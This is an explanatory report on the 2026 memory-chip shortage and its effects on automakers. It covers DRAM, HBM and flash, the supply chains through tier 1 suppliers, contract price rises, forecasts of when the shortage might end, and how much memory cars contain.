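# The memory chip shortage facing automakers in 2026

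## What was reported in February 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Since late 2025 automakers, like makers of phones, computers and game consoles, have been paying much more for memory chips. The cause is demand from companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), which need very large amounts of memory. The three firms that make most of it (Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron Technology of the United States) earn more from those companies than from automakers. In February 2026 several news outlets warned that car production might suffer as it had during the pandemic, when a shortage of other kinds of chip stopped assembly lines. That earlier shortage reduced production by more than 10 million cars in 2021 alone, according to Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S (2025), writing for the forecasting firm S&P Global Mobility.

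*AI Data Center Demand May Cause A New Chip Shortage* was one of the February warnings, published by the American car website Jalopnik in the week after an investor conference on February 11. Jalopnik argued that AI data centers are taking the world's memory chips and that, because cars depend on chips, buyers could expect car shortages and very high prices for the rest. Jalopnik did little reporting of its own, relying on Heise Online, Counterpoint Research, TrendForce, Micron, Bloomberg and a remark by Ford's finance chief. Only Bloomberg and the Ford remark deal with automakers' supply in 2026. Understanding why the other sources fall short requires knowing which products are called "memory".

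### The kinds of memory

When automakers speak of a memory shortage, they mostly mean a shortage of dynamic random access memory, or DRAM. DRAM is a computer's working memory, which holds whatever the processor needs at the moment, such as the stretch of map on a navigation screen. Each bit is a small electric charge that soon leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing it (hence "dynamic"), and the contents vanish when the power goes off. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes DRAM as slower than the memory on the processor itself, which costs at least a hundred times as much per byte, and faster than the devices that keep data with the power off.

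NAND flash is one of the slower kinds of memory. It is the chip inside USB sticks and solid-state drives (SSDs), and memory makers produce it on different lines from DRAM. A car stores its maps and software in flash and copies them into DRAM to use them. Hard disk drives instead store data as magnetic patterns on spinning platters, and only Western Digital, Seagate and Toshiba still make them.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a type of DRAM. Manufacturers stack the chips 12 or even 16 layers high, connect them vertically through the silicon, and put the stack close to an AI processor. More data can then reach the processor in a given time, which Scientific American's *The AI boom has a memory problem* compares to adding lanes to a highway. Cars use ordinary DRAM, but HBM matters to automakers because it takes up wafers, the silicon discs on which factories build chips, that could otherwise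 be used to make ordinary DRAM.

Ordinary DRAM comes in generations. DDR4 is older, DDR5 is newer and faster (DDR stands for "double data rate"), and LPDDR4 and LPDDR5 are the low-power versions. Noble explained in the Detroit News later in February (*A new microchip shortage is looming. Automakers are racing to prepare*) that the car industry has mainly used DDR4 and LPDDR4, while AI customers mostly want the fifth generation. A circuit designed for one generation can't simply use the other.

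### Jalopnik's evidence

Jalopnik's first piece of evidence is that Western Digital and Seagate had sold most of their 2026 output. Its source, *WD and Seagate confirm* from the German technology news site Heise Online, is about hard disk drives. The two chief executives had told analysts that their production for the year was sold out or nearly sold out. Western Digital had firm orders from its seven largest customers. Seagate had allocated all its "nearline" drives, the server models that make up 87% of its hard drive sales. Most of the early agreements for 2026 came from hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centers, who want the drives for uses such as storing training data.

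The Heise article mentions neither cars nor DRAM. It discusses chips only when it reports that data center operators who cannot get enough hard drives are buying SSDs instead, and that many SSDs in German shops had become about 50% more expensive since the summer of 2025. Cars contain flash storage, which SSDs also use, so there is a weak connection. But a shortage of hard drives does not reduce the supply of DRAM, and carmakers do not need Seagate's server drives. The article is good evidence that AI companies were buying hardware a year or more ahead, but it is not evidence about the supply of memory chips for cars.

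Jalopnik conflated the products, which is somewhat understandable because all of them were scarce at the same time. Reuters' *AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025) had described a shortage of almost every type of memory, and also mentioned Japanese shops that limited how many hard drives a customer could buy.

Jalopnik reports that memory prices rose 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026), by the market research firm Counterpoint Research, gives a range of 80% to 90% as of February 5 and names DRAM for general-purpose servers as the main driver. Counterpoint gave no price for the memory in cars, but it did observe that LPDDR4 was in short supply and that phone makers were ordering less of it and more LPDDR5. Jalopnik left out this observation, which is more relevant to cars than the 90% figure.

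Jalopnik also reported that Dell had raised its computer prices by 15% to 20% "as a result", and that Lenovo would probably follow. But the order of events is wrong, because a price jump cannot have caused an increase that was expected the quarter before. TrendForce's *Memory Crunch Hits PCs* (2025), dated December 5, relays what unnamed industry sources expected Dell to do later that month. Ten days later, TrendForce's *Dell Reportedly Plans 10–30% Hikes on Commercial PCs From Dec. 17* (2025) gave a different range, 10% to 30%, for business customers, depending on the contract. Higher memory prices were certainly behind the increases in both reports, but both reports concern office computers.

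The last piece of indirect evidence is Micron's announcement on December 3 that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory and storage brand, and ship the last products in February 2026 (Micron, 2025). Micron said it was doing this to improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". The announcement does not mention automakers, but Jalopnik sets it beside an older Micron blog post on how much memory cars need, implying that the company had abandoned carmakers. Crucial's customers were people buying parts for their own computers, so closing the brand frees chips for others, possibly including suppliers to the car industry.

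The same blog post led to a different mistake in *The Next Car Chip Shortage Is Coming. Blame AI* (Ismail, 2026), on the car website The Drive. The article repeats the post's figure of 90 gigabytes (GB) of memory in the average vehicle, but Micron had counted DRAM and NAND flash together. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, put the DRAM alone at about 16 GB in today's average car, as TechSpot reported. Ismail also mentions that a 16 GB stick of computer memory now costs $240. A reader who applied that price to all 90 GB would conclude that a car holds about $1,350 worth of DRAM, when the bank UBS, in the Detroit News article, estimated $25 to $150.

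### What Bloomberg and Ford contributed

The Bloomberg story has the widest reach of these sources. Mochizuki and colleagues (2026) reported in *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large companies had signaled since the start of the year that the DRAM shortage would constrain production. The story compares the shortage with the one during the pandemic, when a lack of cheap, basic chips paralyzed automakers from Ford to Volkswagen. But most of its detail is about phones, consoles and laptops, and it names no automaker that had cut output in 2026 for lack of memory.

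Tesla is the only automaker it names among the companies warning of constraints. Elon Musk spoke of hitting a "chip wall" while arguing for a Tesla chip factory. In the earnings call passage that Jalopnik quotes, he placed the probable constraint "in three or four years" and was talking about logic chips as well as memory. His warning concerns Tesla's ambitions around 2029 or 2030 and has little bearing on whether a factory could build cars in the spring of 2026.

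The Bloomberg story's only remark about what car companies were doing at the time came from MS Hwang, an analyst at Counterpoint. Hwang expected DRAM shortages in electronics, telecoms and cars to last all year, and said, "We are already seeing signs of panic buying within the auto sector." Panic buying means ordering more than one needs for fear of getting nothing later, and it can cause a shortage even when supply would otherwise be adequate. Hwang gave no quantities and named no buyers. In December, Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S had already written of panic among automakers and their suppliers, and of DRAM stocks running out.

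Ford sounded calmer. At the Wolfe Research conference in New York on February 11, analyst Emmanuel Rosner asked Ford's chief financial officer, Sherry House, whether the DRAM shortage was a large issue in the shorter or longer term. House replied that Ford was actively managing it. "At this point in time", she said, the company believed it had "access to sufficient supply", but it was seeing pressure on prices and had included that in its plans. She did not address the longer term before Rosner moved on to other costs, according to the company's transcript, *Wolfe Research Global Auto, Auto Tech And Semiconductor Conference* (2026).

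The rest of the session suggests that Ford was not very worried about its memory supply. House described plans to build about 150,000 more F-Series pickups than in 2025, and the Dearborn truck plant had just started a third shift. She discussed aluminum at length as a risk to those plans, because a supplier's mill was out of action. A finance chief has reasons to sound confident in front of investors, so her statements about supply are not conclusive. Still, a company that expected to run out of memory within months would probably not have added a shift. Jalopnik and The Drive both quoted her accurately, but their headlines gave the opposite impression.

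Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, had likewise told investors in January that she saw no issue that would affect the company's ability to produce, Noble reported. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, said only that it was monitoring the situation and working on ways to limit disruption.

### How memory reaches an automaker

House's phrase "access to supply" fits the way the industry buys memory, because an automaker often does not purchase the chips in its cars. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which S&P Global (2026) estimates provide 88% of automotive DRAM, sell chips to a tier 1 supplier, a company such as Bosch or Denso that delivers finished electronic units. The supplier mounts the memory on a circuit board next to the main processor and adds the software and housing. The automaker receives a complete cockpit system (the computer behind the screens, instruments and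 navigation) or a computer for driver assistance functions such as automatic braking.

The supplier therefore bears a price rise first, because it has to pay for the chips before it can renegotiate the price of the unit. Fusion Worldwide's *Automotive and Industrial Supply Chain Risk* describes this delay. Fusion distributes chips and has an interest in publicizing such problems, but Bosch's experience is consistent with its account. The head of one of Bosch's divisions in China said in Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* that higher memory prices had added about €2 billion to the group's costs worldwide by November 2026. In February, UBS expected automakers to end up covering about 80% of the increase and suppliers the rest.

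Physical shortages reach automakers by the same route. A memory maker with too few chips puts its customers on allocation, meaning it divides up what it has and some get less than they ordered. A supplier that gets less then has fewer finished units for its automakers. An automaker can therefore run short of memory even if it ordered no chips itself, and it may depend on its suppliers to warn it in time. Visteon, a Michigan maker of cockpit electronics, told investors in February that it should largely be able to meet its customers' demand for the year, perhaps with some delays, and that it was looking to those customers to cover the higher prices.

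Automakers sometimes also contract directly with memory makers. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026) lists Micron's supply agreements with suppliers including Denso, Harman and Visteon, and separate agreements with two automakers, Ford and General Motors. An automaker may therefore have a contract with the memory maker and still receive the chips inside a part made by another company.

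### What had happened by February, and what people expected

The best-supported observation from early 2026 is that memory prices had risen sharply. A UBS report that Noble cited in February found that companies were reporting increases of more than 100% on DRAM chips. Some automakers were already affected. Xiaomi's chairman, Lei Jun, said in early January that memory costs were rising every quarter and adding thousands of yuan to the cost of each new SU7 car, according to Gasgoo's *Is the Auto Chip Shortage Coming Again?* (2026). Panic buying was also observed, though the evidence for it is weaker. None of the reports from Jalopnik, Bloomberg, The Drive and the Detroit News named an assembly line that had stopped for lack of memory chips.

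Lost production was a prediction, and forecasters disagreed about how likely it was. A supply chain executive at the Chinese automaker Li Auto warned that deliveries of automotive memory could fall below 50% of orders in 2026. David Lesne of UBS thought shortages were more likely in 12 to 24 months than immediately. Phil Amsrud, an analyst at S&P Global, told the Detroit News that there was "a reasonable risk" of a shortage, though he said he was partly guessing. He added that even the worst case should not be as bad as the pandemic.

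Much of the coverage goes back to the December forecast by Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S. Gizmodo had cited S&P's analysis in January, before Jalopnik wrote, in an article suggesting that automakers could be hit hardest. The forecast is easy to summarize in alarming terms because Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S warn near the start of a crunch that "could rival the previous shortages". Further down, they write that they expected prices in new contracts to rise by 70% to 100% in 2026, but did not expect the increase to reduce the number of cars built, apart from isolated disruptions that panic buying might cause. They saw a greater danger from 2028, when they expected the older generations of memory to be unavailable at any price.

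They expected production to hold up in 2026 and 2027 because, they argued, memory makers would keep supplying automakers as long as automakers paid as much for a wafer's output as other industries would.

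## How AI data centers take memory capacity from other buyers

The argument by Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S depends on how much a memory maker could earn by using a wafer for something other than car memory. Orders from AI companies have greatly raised that amount, and they leave fewer wafers for everyone else.

### From an AI order to a shortage of ordinary memory

The process starts when a company such as Microsoft or Amazon orders AI processors, typically from Nvidia. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. According to Mochizuki and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell processor comes with 192 GB, six times what a powerful PC would need, and a server rack with 72 of these processors holds 13.4 TB.

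Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung, said in September 2026 that HBM and ordinary DRAM share wafer capacity, so growth in one leaves less of it for the other. His remarks appear in Bu's *Samsung: HBM to Take Nearly 30% of DRAM Capacity Next Year* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the financial site Wallstreetcn.

HBM also needs more wafer capacity per gigabyte than DDR5. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), dated December 17, Sanjay Mehrotra referred to "the 3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5", meaning that the wafer capacity that yields one gigabyte of HBM could yield about three gigabytes of DDR5. He said the ratio would increase with future generations of HBM. By June 2026 Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, was putting it at more than three, according to a research note by S&P Global. HBM needs more capacity partly because the chips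 in a stack need space for their vertical connections, and partly because a single faulty layer can ruin the whole stack.

At a three-to-one ratio, the HBM in one of those Nvidia racks uses wafers that could have produced about 40 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for some 2,500 cars at Mehrotra's average of 16 GB each. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because cars need specially tested chips, and a memory maker with spare wafers might well sell the output to someone else.

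### A worked example

Suppose a company makes 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM a week and each wafer yields one unit of memory. It then moves 20 of the wafers to HBM.

Buyers of ordinary DRAM get 80 units instead of 100, a fall of 20%. AI companies gain about 6.7 units from the 20 HBM wafers, which yield a third of a unit each. Total output therefore falls by about 13%, to 86.7 units.

More generally, if a share *s* of the wafers moves to HBM and the ratio is *r*, ordinary output falls by *s* and total output falls by *s* × (1 − 1/*r*). For a given number of wafers moved, other buyers lose the same amount whatever the ratio is. The ratio does affect how many wafers the maker has to move to fill an HBM order. An order for 10 units takes 30 wafers at three to one and 40 at four to one.

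If HBM's share of capacity rises from 20% to 30% and the number of wafers stays the same, ordinary DRAM's share falls from 80% to 70%, and its output falls by an eighth. Bu writes that the squeeze on ordinary DRAM could be two to three times as large as the change in HBM's share, but that counts the ratio twice.

The example's proportions are close to the real ones. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of both wafers and bits, which allows an outside check of Micron's ratio.

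| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers (TrendForce) | HBM's share of DRAM bits (TrendForce) | Share of bits if the ratio were exactly 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 9% |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 12.5% |

TrendForce's wafer figures cover the three largest makers and all its figures are rounded, so the match is approximate. Still, it supports a ratio of about three.

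### What the example leaves out

The example holds the number of wafers and the yield of each wafer fixed, but in reality both grow. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits of DRAM in 2026 than in 2025. Buyers of ordinary memory may therefore receive as much as they did the year before, or more, and still be short because demand has grown faster.

Data centers also buy ordinary DRAM in enormous quantities. An AI server contains conventional processors (CPUs) as well as AI processors, and each CPU needs its own memory. TrendForce explained in May 2026 that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, give CPUs more work because the CPUs handle scheduling and data preparation. AI servers used to have one CPU for every eight AI processors. The ratio is moving toward one for every four, and Nvidia's 72-processor rack has one for every two.

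Figures for HBM exclude the other memory that AI servers use, which may account for more demand than HBM does. Simon Chen, chairman of the Taiwanese memory company Adata, has said HBM and AI servers together could account for nearly 70% of DRAM output in 2027, according to Notebookcheck's *AI demand could leave PC makers fighting over shrinking DRAM supply*. If HBM takes 30% of the wafers, as TrendForce expects, about 40% would go to other memory for AI servers. Adata benefits when buyers expect a shortage, so Chen's figure is best treated as a rough guess from someone close to the trade.

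Data centers have also begun buying low-power memory (LPDDR), which chipmakers developed for phones and which new car designs use. Micron says its low-power server modules use a third of the power of standard ones. This memory is also in short supply. TrendForce reported in August that Nvidia had halved the amount on one of its next-generation modules after concluding that LPDDR5X would probably remain scarce through 2027. Automakers that move from LPDDR4 to the newer generation are therefore moving to memory that AI companies also want.

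### Which memory earns the most

HBM's higher profitability seems to explain the shift in 2024 and most of 2025. This is the usual explanation, and the one Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S give, but it has been out of date since early 2026.

Memory makers set HBM prices once a year. Nvidia opened talks for its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and the early prices were well below those for 2025, according to TrendForce's account in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. From the third quarter of 2025, cloud companies rushed to buy DDR5 for their servers. DDR5 prices rose every quarter while HBM prices stayed fixed by contract. By the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce calculated, a wafer of server DDR5 was bringing in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM.

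Memory makers therefore have a reason either to move some wafers back to ordinary DRAM or to demand much higher prices for HBM, and they have done the latter. Bu reports that TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that HBM will become increasingly expensive relative to other memory for the rest of the decade. Even Nvidia is affected by the competition for wafers. TrendForce reported in August that the company was considering lower-specification HBM for a 2027 processor, partly because the general DRAM shortage would limit the wafers available.

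It makes little difference to automakers which of the two products is ahead, because the rival bidder for the wafer is a data center either way. In the quarter Micron reported in December 2025, its unit that sells memory to cloud companies had a gross margin of 66%, while its automotive and embedded unit had 45%, the lowest of the company's four units. But the automotive unit's margin had risen by 14 percentage points in three months, mainly because of higher prices, which lends some support to the S&P forecast that automakers could keep their supply by paying more.

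Micron decided to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, after about three decades. Kelt Reeves, who runs the American PC maker Falcon Northwest, told Bloomberg that the news set off a "stampede" for stock, which pushed prices to new highs in January. Micron has not dropped automakers, and said in the December remarks that it was investing in long-term supply of older memory for car and industrial customers from its factory in Virginia.

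### Contract prices and spot prices

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with the memory makers, now usually every quarter. A manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung used to review such contracts about once a year. Spot prices, which buyers pay for chips available immediately, change daily. Contract prices are the better guide to memory costs for cars, since suppliers such as Denso and Visteon have supply agreements.

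Forecasters kept underestimating the rise in contract prices. In late October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast of the fourth-quarter increase for ordinary DRAM from 8–13% to 18–23%. A month later, SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported a forecast of 45–50%. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast from 55–60% to 90–95% on February 2. If the midpoints of the latest forecasts are compounded, memory that cost $100 in the third quarter of 2025 would cost about $148 in the fourth quarter and $284 in the first quarter of 2026.

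Counterpoint's figure for the same quarter, a price increase of 80% to 90%, is close to TrendForce's, so the number Jalopnik used was sound for the market as a whole. S&P Global reported that automotive LPDDR4 prices had risen more slowly, by about 70% over the full year to January.

The increases then became smaller. Several makers had already included expected later increases in their second-quarter prices, as TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) explains, and some American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that limit further increases. TrendForce forecast an increase of 13–18% for the third quarter. By then, according to its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. TrendForce expects an increase of 10–15% for the fourth quarter, or 15–20% including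 HBM. That forecast still stood on December 1, when Evertiq published *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, based on Counterpoint's figures, while shipments had grown only about 4%. The average price across all types of DRAM must therefore have been about four and a half times what it was the year before. The 4% growth in shipments is also far below the 20% that Micron had expected for 2026.

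These averages probably understate what buyers without a long-term agreement are paying. Price ceilings now cover nearly half of purchase volume, according to TrendForce data reported by Evertiq. The cloud companies that obtained those ceilings then ordered more server memory, which was the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

Kwon's *Diverging Forecasts for Next Year's Memory Market* (2026), a Korean-language article from the news site iNews24, gives the latest spot prices, from November 27. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71 on average and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip $60.33. Both had slipped by less than 1% since the previous trading session, too little to indicate a turn in the market. Eight gigabits make one gigabyte, so DDR4 cost about $43 per gigabyte and DDR5 about $30. The older, slower memory was over 40% more expensive, as one would expect when makers are withdrawing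 a product that some customers still need. These prices are for PC chips, and automotive-grade memory is priced separately.

### Why supply did not catch up

High prices normally lead memory makers to build factories, often too many, and then prices collapse. The last collapse helps explain the present shortage. S&P Global writes that makers had too much capacity in 2023, lost a lot of money, and were cautious about investing again just as demand from data centers took off. Lockwood, who runs a technical website on data storage, also traces the shortage to factories that makers chose not to build after the pandemic-era glut.

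Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S give a slightly different account, in which investment has surged since 2023 but the makers failed to foresee how much memory AI companies would want. Bloomberg reports that the three makers put most of their investment into HBM. This may reconcile the two accounts, because the makers could have spent heavily without adding much capacity for ordinary memory.

A new memory factory takes 18 months to two years from the first investment to produce good chips in volume, according to Yicai Global. Micron's schedule is slower. It planned to start building its second Idaho factory in 2026 and have it running by the end of 2028. In New York, it planned to break ground in early 2026 and expects supply from 2030. Its first Idaho factory, already under way, should produce its first wafers in mid-2027. Micron also said that cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made,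 were taking longer to build everywhere.

Until the new halls are ready, most growth has to come from packing more bits onto each wafer. Micron expected its newest production process to provide most of its DRAM growth in 2026. SK Hynix's plant at Cheongju was the only new one likely to add output that year, according to an analysis by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which the Korean news site Digital Today reported in April. Samsung was building a line at Pyeongtaek, but mainly for HBM. Output would have to grow 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 to meet demand, but Counterpoint expected about 7.5%.

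The same article states that existing plans would meet only 60% of demand, but this is probably garbled. Two years of 12% growth add up to about 25%, which would not close a gap of that size. Since 7.5 is roughly 60% of 12, the figure more likely means that the plans cover 60% of the *growth* in demand.

Multi-year contracts also reduce the memory available to other buyers. Micron had signed 16 "strategic customer agreements" by its June 2026 earnings call and 26 by the next one on September 30. According to Bao's *Micron Earnings Call*, a Chinese-language report on Wallstreetcn, the agreements are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants it. They represent about $150 billion in future sales, and some run until 2031. Customers have backed them with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. More than 75% of Micron's 2027 output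 already had a committed buyer.

Such contracts reduce the amount of memory that later buyers can get at any price, though they don't reduce the total supply. Few companies outside the AI business can afford deposits this large. In the longer run the contracts should help supply, because a maker that knows it can sell its output is less afraid of another slump like the one in 2023. Micron's finance chief said the contracts gave the company enough certainty about demand to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, with most of the increase going into factory buildings. Micron had planned to spend $20 billion in all of fiscal 2026.

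### How much of 2027's output is left

Yicai Global, citing TrendForce data, reported in November that the three big makers had already allocated most of their 2027 DRAM and HBM output. Cloud and AI companies had secured the bulk of it. Other customers were getting only 60% to 70% of the volumes they had requested, and automotive-grade chips had no priority.

The 60% to 70% figure is older than that. In August the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes ran Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026), based on unnamed industry sources, and Notebookcheck cited the figure from DigiTimes three days later. TrendForce may have reached the same result independently or picked up the same industry estimate. Notebookcheck noted that the makers had not confirmed the reported allocations. Micron later said that over 75% of its 2027 output was committed, which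 suggests that most of its capacity was sold rather than all of it, although a maker can also set aside chips for customers who have signed no agreement. Bao's *2027 Capacity Already Sold Out* says the allocations included small buyers without agreements.

The percentage compares deliveries with requests, and panic buying inflates the requests, so it does not show that automakers will have a third less memory in 2027. A supplier that normally uses 100 chips but requests 150 and receives 100 gets 67% of its request and has no shortage. In Bao's account, the estimate also applies mainly to phone and PC makers, who buy far more memory than the car industry. Still, if the estimate is right, a buyer outside the AI business could not count on getting its full order.

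In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. This may describe the supply left for buyers without contracts. It probably doesn't refer to total output, since TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers added capacity.

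### When the shortage might end

The forecasts differ by several years, partly because they are forecasts of different things.

| Forecaster | Date | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | May 2026 | Conditions for the car industry improve toward the end of the decade |
| Micron | June 2026 | Supply stays tight beyond 2027 |
| Micron, as reported by Bao | September 2026 | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026, with no balance in sight |
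| Samsung, as reported by Kwon | October 2026 | Shortage lasts through 2028 |
| CITIC Securities, as reported by Yicai Global | November 2026 | No meaningful relief before new capacity opens in 2028 |
| TrendForce, as reported by Kwon | November 2026 | Supply short in 2027, but prices possibly flat in the second half |

The memory makers know the most about their own factories, but they also have an interest in telling customers that the shortage will last, because it encourages them to sign long contracts. Their actions are consistent with what they say, however. SK Hynix said in October that, counting deals still under negotiation, it had effectively sold its DRAM and HBM output through 2029. Customers would not commit that far ahead if they expected memory to be plentiful in 2028, though customers could be wrong, as the makers were before 2023.

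TrendForce, whose outlook sounds the most encouraging, expects memory prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. At a presentation in Seoul on November 18, it forecast increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases would leave memory 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilize around the middle of the year. Neither forecast has prices returning close to their 2025 level.

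Flash storage is likely to become cheaper sooner than DRAM. TrendForce expects contract prices for NAND flash to be flat or up to 5% lower in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall from the second quarter, because Chinese cloud companies have cut their SSD orders while production is growing. News of falling "memory prices" in 2027 may therefore be about flash. A surplus of flash does not increase the supply of DRAM, which is made on different production lines.

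CITIC's forecast of relief in 2028 is plausible for the market as a whole, given when the new factories are due, though Micron's second Idaho plant would contribute little before 2029. S&P's later date is specific to cars and depends on the Chinese memory maker CXMT expanding its automotive production and on automakers completing their move to newer memory. New factories will be of limited use for cars designed around LPDDR4, which Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expect to run out in 2028.

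## What memory does in a car and how much a car contains

Most processors in a car are small and need no DRAM. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S write that the DRAM is in the cockpit system and the advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which include automatic braking and lane keeping. Both process images, which take up far more memory than readings from an engine or a window switch.

### From a camera image to the brakes

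In a car with camera-based automatic braking, a camera behind the windshield sends pictures to a system on chip (SoC), a main processor that combines several functions on one chip. Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with two bytes per pixel. Each picture takes up about 4 megabytes (MB), and the camera produces about 124 MB a second.

The SoC writes each picture into DRAM as it arrives. Image-processing circuits read it back, remove noise, correct for glare or darkness, and write a cleaner version. A neural network then searches the cleaned picture for vehicles and pedestrians. The network's parameters, often millions of numbers, are also in DRAM because the chip uses them for every picture. Next, the software compares each object's position with its position in earlier pictures to work out how fast the car is approaching it. If a crash looks likely,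 the SoC sends a short message to the brake controller. New pictures soon overwrite the old ones.

Only DRAM has the capacity and speed for this kind of work, according to Synopsys' *Understanding Automotive DDR DRAM* (2016). Synopsys sells designs for the circuits that connect processors to DRAM, and the article is ten years old, but S&P Global described the same uses in June 2025. DRAM is hard to use at the windshield because the chips lose their charge faster when they are hot, and a car parked in the sun can get very hot. Memory makers therefore design special versions for cars. Engineers also add error correction, because stray particles can change a stored bit.

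In 2016 most of the DRAM in cars was still in entertainment and navigation systems. But 20 automakers that together sold 99% of U.S. cars had already said they would make automatic emergency braking standard by 2022. That commitment helps explain why DRAM is no longer confined to expensive cars.

### Drawing a cockpit screen

Once the cockpit system has loaded its software into DRAM, it can draw a map. The processor fetches the data for the surrounding area and works out which roads and labels should be visible. The SoC's graphics circuits read this information, calculate the color of every pixel and write the picture to an area of DRAM called a frame buffer. The display circuit reads the buffer, typically 60 times a second, while the graphics circuits prepare the next picture in a second buffer.

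An image for a 1,920-by-720-pixel screen takes up only 5.5 MB at four bytes per pixel, but reading it 60 times a second moves about 330 MB of data per second. Most of the gigabytes of memory are used by software: the operating system, apps, map data, animations and, increasingly, AI assistants.

Some of a car's memory makes up for inefficient software. S&P Global found that automakers and their suppliers install more DRAM than the SoC's data sheet recommends, partly because they know too little about how the chip works. Tesla and the Chinese automaker Nio avoid this by designing their own chips and fitting the software to them.

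### Why an engine controller doesn't need DRAM

A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip that controls one part of a car, such as a window or the engine. A window controller tracks only a few things, such as whether someone is pressing the switch and how hard the motor is working. An engine controller reads more sensors, but they also produce short numbers rather than pictures.

The microcontroller's built-in static memory (SRAM) is enough for this. SRAM holds each bit in a circuit that needs no refreshing. Synopsys writes that designers can put SRAM on the same chip as the processor if the system needs less than a few megabits. A single camera picture from the example above is 33 megabits, which is too large to fit.

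SRAM also suits engines and brakes because some versions tolerate higher temperatures than DRAM and are less prone to errors. DRAM is briefly unavailable while it refreshes, which can be a problem for software that must react at an exact moment. But SRAM costs far too much per bit to replace gigabytes of DRAM. A DRAM shortage doesn't affect the brake controller, which uses SRAM, though it can affect the camera system that triggers the controller.

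### Gigabytes and dollars per car

Traditional cars needed only a few gigabytes of DRAM, according to Gasgoo's *Rising memory chip prices keep automakers under pressure for another year*. The electronics company AIVON describes a Nissan cockpit that still uses half-gigabyte chips of DDR3, the generation before DDR4.

The figure of 16 GB for an average car comes from Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), which specify that such a car has less than Level 2 driver assistance. (The industry numbers automation from Level 0, no active assistance, to Level 5, a car that can always drive itself. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, and "Level 2+" is a loose term for more capable versions.)

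This "average" probably describes a typical car below Level 2+, which would make the average over all cars higher. The Investor's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron race to dominate automotive memory* also reports Micron's statements that cars at Level 2+ or higher carry over five times the memory and storage of an average car, and that they will make up more than 20% of sales in 2026. If a fifth of all cars had five times the true average, they would contain all the memory and the other cars would have none.

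For advanced cars, TrendForce's *How Much Memory Does a Modern Vehicle Need?* passes on estimates from the Taiwanese site TechNews:

- Tesla's driving computer has 32 GB, or 64 GB in the newest version.
- The cockpit system has 24 GB in a Mercedes-Benz and an estimated 16–24 GB in BMW's iX3.
- AI models that run in the car itself need at least 4–12 GB.
- Smaller control units need another 4–8 GB.

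The largest of these figures add up to 108 GB, in line with TrendForce's statement that high-end cars can exceed 100 GB. But that total combines a Tesla computer with a Mercedes cockpit, so it doesn't describe an actual car. The Investor puts premium cars at close to 70 GB. It also gives the Mercedes infotainment system only 4–12 GB, apparently because it mistook the figure for the AI models for that of the whole system.

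The sources give dollar values for the memory in basic and premium cars but not in a typical one, though Gasgoo's figures allow a rough estimate. Gasgoo writes that "intelligent" cars generally have 16–32 GB, and that memory for mid-range and high-end models cost $40–$90 per car before the price rise. If both ranges describe the same cars, a gigabyte cost roughly $2.50 to $2.80, and a typical car's 16 GB cost $40 to $45. Gasgoo's cost range may include flash, in which case the DRAM cost less.

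| Type of car | DRAM | Value of the DRAM in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A few GB | Under $10 |
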